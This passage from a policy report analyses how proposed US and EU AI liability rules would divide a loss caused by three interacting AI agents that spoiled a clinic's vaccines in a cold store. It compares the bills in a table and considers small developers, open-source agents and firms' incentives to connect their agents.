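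Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The clinic is such a third party, but its best claim is against C as a deployer. Making developers easier to sue also does not settle how several companies should divide a loss.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer strictly liable for harm from a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition, and liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or caused harm by deliberately misusing it.

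The bill does cover harm involving two companies. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place and can then claim the money back from the developer. This would protect a victim when the developer has disappeared, but the deployer would recover little from a bankrupt company. If both companies contributed to the harm, each could be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means that each company owes the whole loss.

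The bill has no special rule for harm that several products cause together. The clinic would have to show that one of the agents, most likely C's, was defective or carelessly designed. If the clinic is a company, it might not be able to sue, because the section on private lawsuits mentions only individuals, although other headings refer to harm to businesses.

**Catastrophic harm.** The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from an advocacy group, not a bill before Congress. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

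- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption to critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

All the developers of powerful models in a chain would be jointly and severally liable, then divide the loss according to each one's contribution. Deployers would be exempt. The clinic's loss is less than a thousandth of the property threshold, but the bill also counts total harm over any 12-month period, so the same model failure at 1,112 similar cold stores within a year could qualify.

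None of the bills in Congress appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills not passed by then will lapse unless someone reintroduces them.

### The withdrawn European directive

The European Union came closer to adopting special rules for AI. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Each victim could have received up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage, which would have covered the clinic's loss if C's agent had counted as high-risk.

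In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the much weaker AI Liability Directive. Claimants would usually still have had to prove fault, but courts could then in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The directive would also have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission planned to review later whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

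In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics had argued that the directive would overlap with the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. That is a fair point about defective products used by consumers, but the Product Liability Directive does not cover a business like the clinic. The withdrawn directive would probably not have changed the outcome for the clinic, because it had no rule for agents that cause harm together and the clinic's main difficulty is proving fault, not causation.

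### The proposals applied to the cold store

The table assumes that all three agents worked as designed and that every company can pay. It uses the Shapley shares where A, B and C divide the loss under strict liability. It omits the Hawley–Murphy bill and the Future of Life Institute's model bill because neither covers the clinic's loss.

| Proposal | Who pays the clinic first | Who bears the loss in the end | What the clinic must prove | What each firm is led to do |
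|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | Nobody, unless a negligence claim succeeds | The clinic, unless a negligence claim succeeds | Carelessness, because there is no orchestrator | Orchestrator developers vet agents; others may avoid orchestrators |
| Joint liability by default, with fault | Any careless company the clinic chooses | The careless companies | Carelessness and causation | A, B and C take care and choose partners that can pay |
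| One company pays first, here C | C | A $350,000, B $200,000, C $350,000 | That the agents contributed to the loss | C buys insurance and keeps good logs; none has enough reason to take its precaution |
| Strict liability within one hop | C | C | That C's agent cut the cooling and spoilt the vaccines | C checks its bays; A and B change nothing |
| Liability of the platform operator | The building's owner | The owner, unless its contracts pass the loss on | That the owner failed to use its controls | The owner tests agents together and suspends those in a loop |
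| The group as one entity | The group's fund | A, B and C, as they agreed | That the group's agents caused the loss | Members monitor one another, or avoid forming a group |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | An insurer or the fund | All companies that pay premiums or contributions | A loss that the scheme covers | Companies take care if it lowers their premiums |
| CLAIM Act | Probably a developer, if the claim succeeds | That developer | Less than now | Developers add safeguards; deployers change little |
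| AI LEAD Act | The developer of C's agent, if the clinic can sue | That developer | A defect or careless design | Developers build in safer defaults and give warnings |

The one-hop rule does best in this case because the clinic is paid in full and C has a reason to prevent the loss. Adding contribution claims against careless companies would make the rule fairer when the last agent acted on false information. Compulsory insurance would protect the clinic if C could not pay. This combination would work better for agents that control physical equipment than for pricing agents, because when several sellers keep prices high, each overcharges its own customers, and the one-hop rule would treat every seller as the last company in the chain.

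### Small developers and open-source agents

Compulsory insurance would burden small companies most. The expected cold-store loss is $15,000 a year for each company if they share it equally. If an insurer charged $20,000 to allow for its costs and profit, a start-up with annual revenue of $200,000 would spend a tenth of it on this one policy. A cap on liability would reduce the premium but leave victims of losses above the cap without full compensation.

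Some American proposals would protect small companies from unfair contracts. The AI LEAD Act would make a clause in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if it unreasonably limited the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would void contracts that force others to cover the liability of a company that develops powerful models. But the AI LEAD Act could hurt a small deployer whose developer went bankrupt, because the deployer would have to pay for a design it could not have changed.

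Open-source developers cannot recall an agent once others have copied it, and may not know who is using it. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI LEAD Act has no similar exemption in its definition of a developer, although a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Under Srinivasan's presumption, a volunteer who wrote free orchestration software could become the main defendant, while the company that made money from running it paid nothing at first.

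The Future of Life Institute would hold developers liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from models they release openly, including modified versions, for five years after release. This rule would give developers a reason to test a model before they lose control of it, but it could also stop some from releasing models that many people would use safely. The proposal limits this effect by exempting models trained with less than a threshold amount of computing power. For ordinary losses, it would be better to hold the company that runs an open-source agent liable, and to cover the loss from a fund when nobody can identify that company.

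### Whether companies would still connect

Any rule that makes companies pay for losses their agents helped to cause also makes it riskier to connect those agents. The cold-store figures show how much. With a plain stock count instead of B's agent, A's share of the loss would be $150,000. With a 5% yearly chance of the incident, connecting to B's agent would change A's expected cost under joint and strict liability as follows:

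| A's choice | A's share if the incident happens | A's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plain stock count | $150,000 | $7,500 |
| Connect to B, which can pay | $350,000 | $17,500 |
| Connect to B, which cannot pay | $450,000 | $22,500 |

Suppose B's agent would save A $12,000 a year but add $30,000 a year to the expected loss. If B could not pay its share, A and C would each bear $15,000 of that added loss, although C never chose to deal with B. A would therefore connect only if B could pay. Some of this reluctance is useful, because the added loss is larger than A's saving.

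Companies might react in less useful ways. They could refuse to deal with any small company rather than check whether it was insured, or buy all their agents from one large vendor. Using one vendor would make it easier to know whom to sue, but one fault could then affect every agent at once.

If the rule applied only to handoffs or contracts, companies could also avoid it by letting their agents read shared data, as C's agent did, instead of sending each other messages. The rule would have to cover influence through shared systems as well as direct messages, or it would push companies towards connections that leave less evidence.
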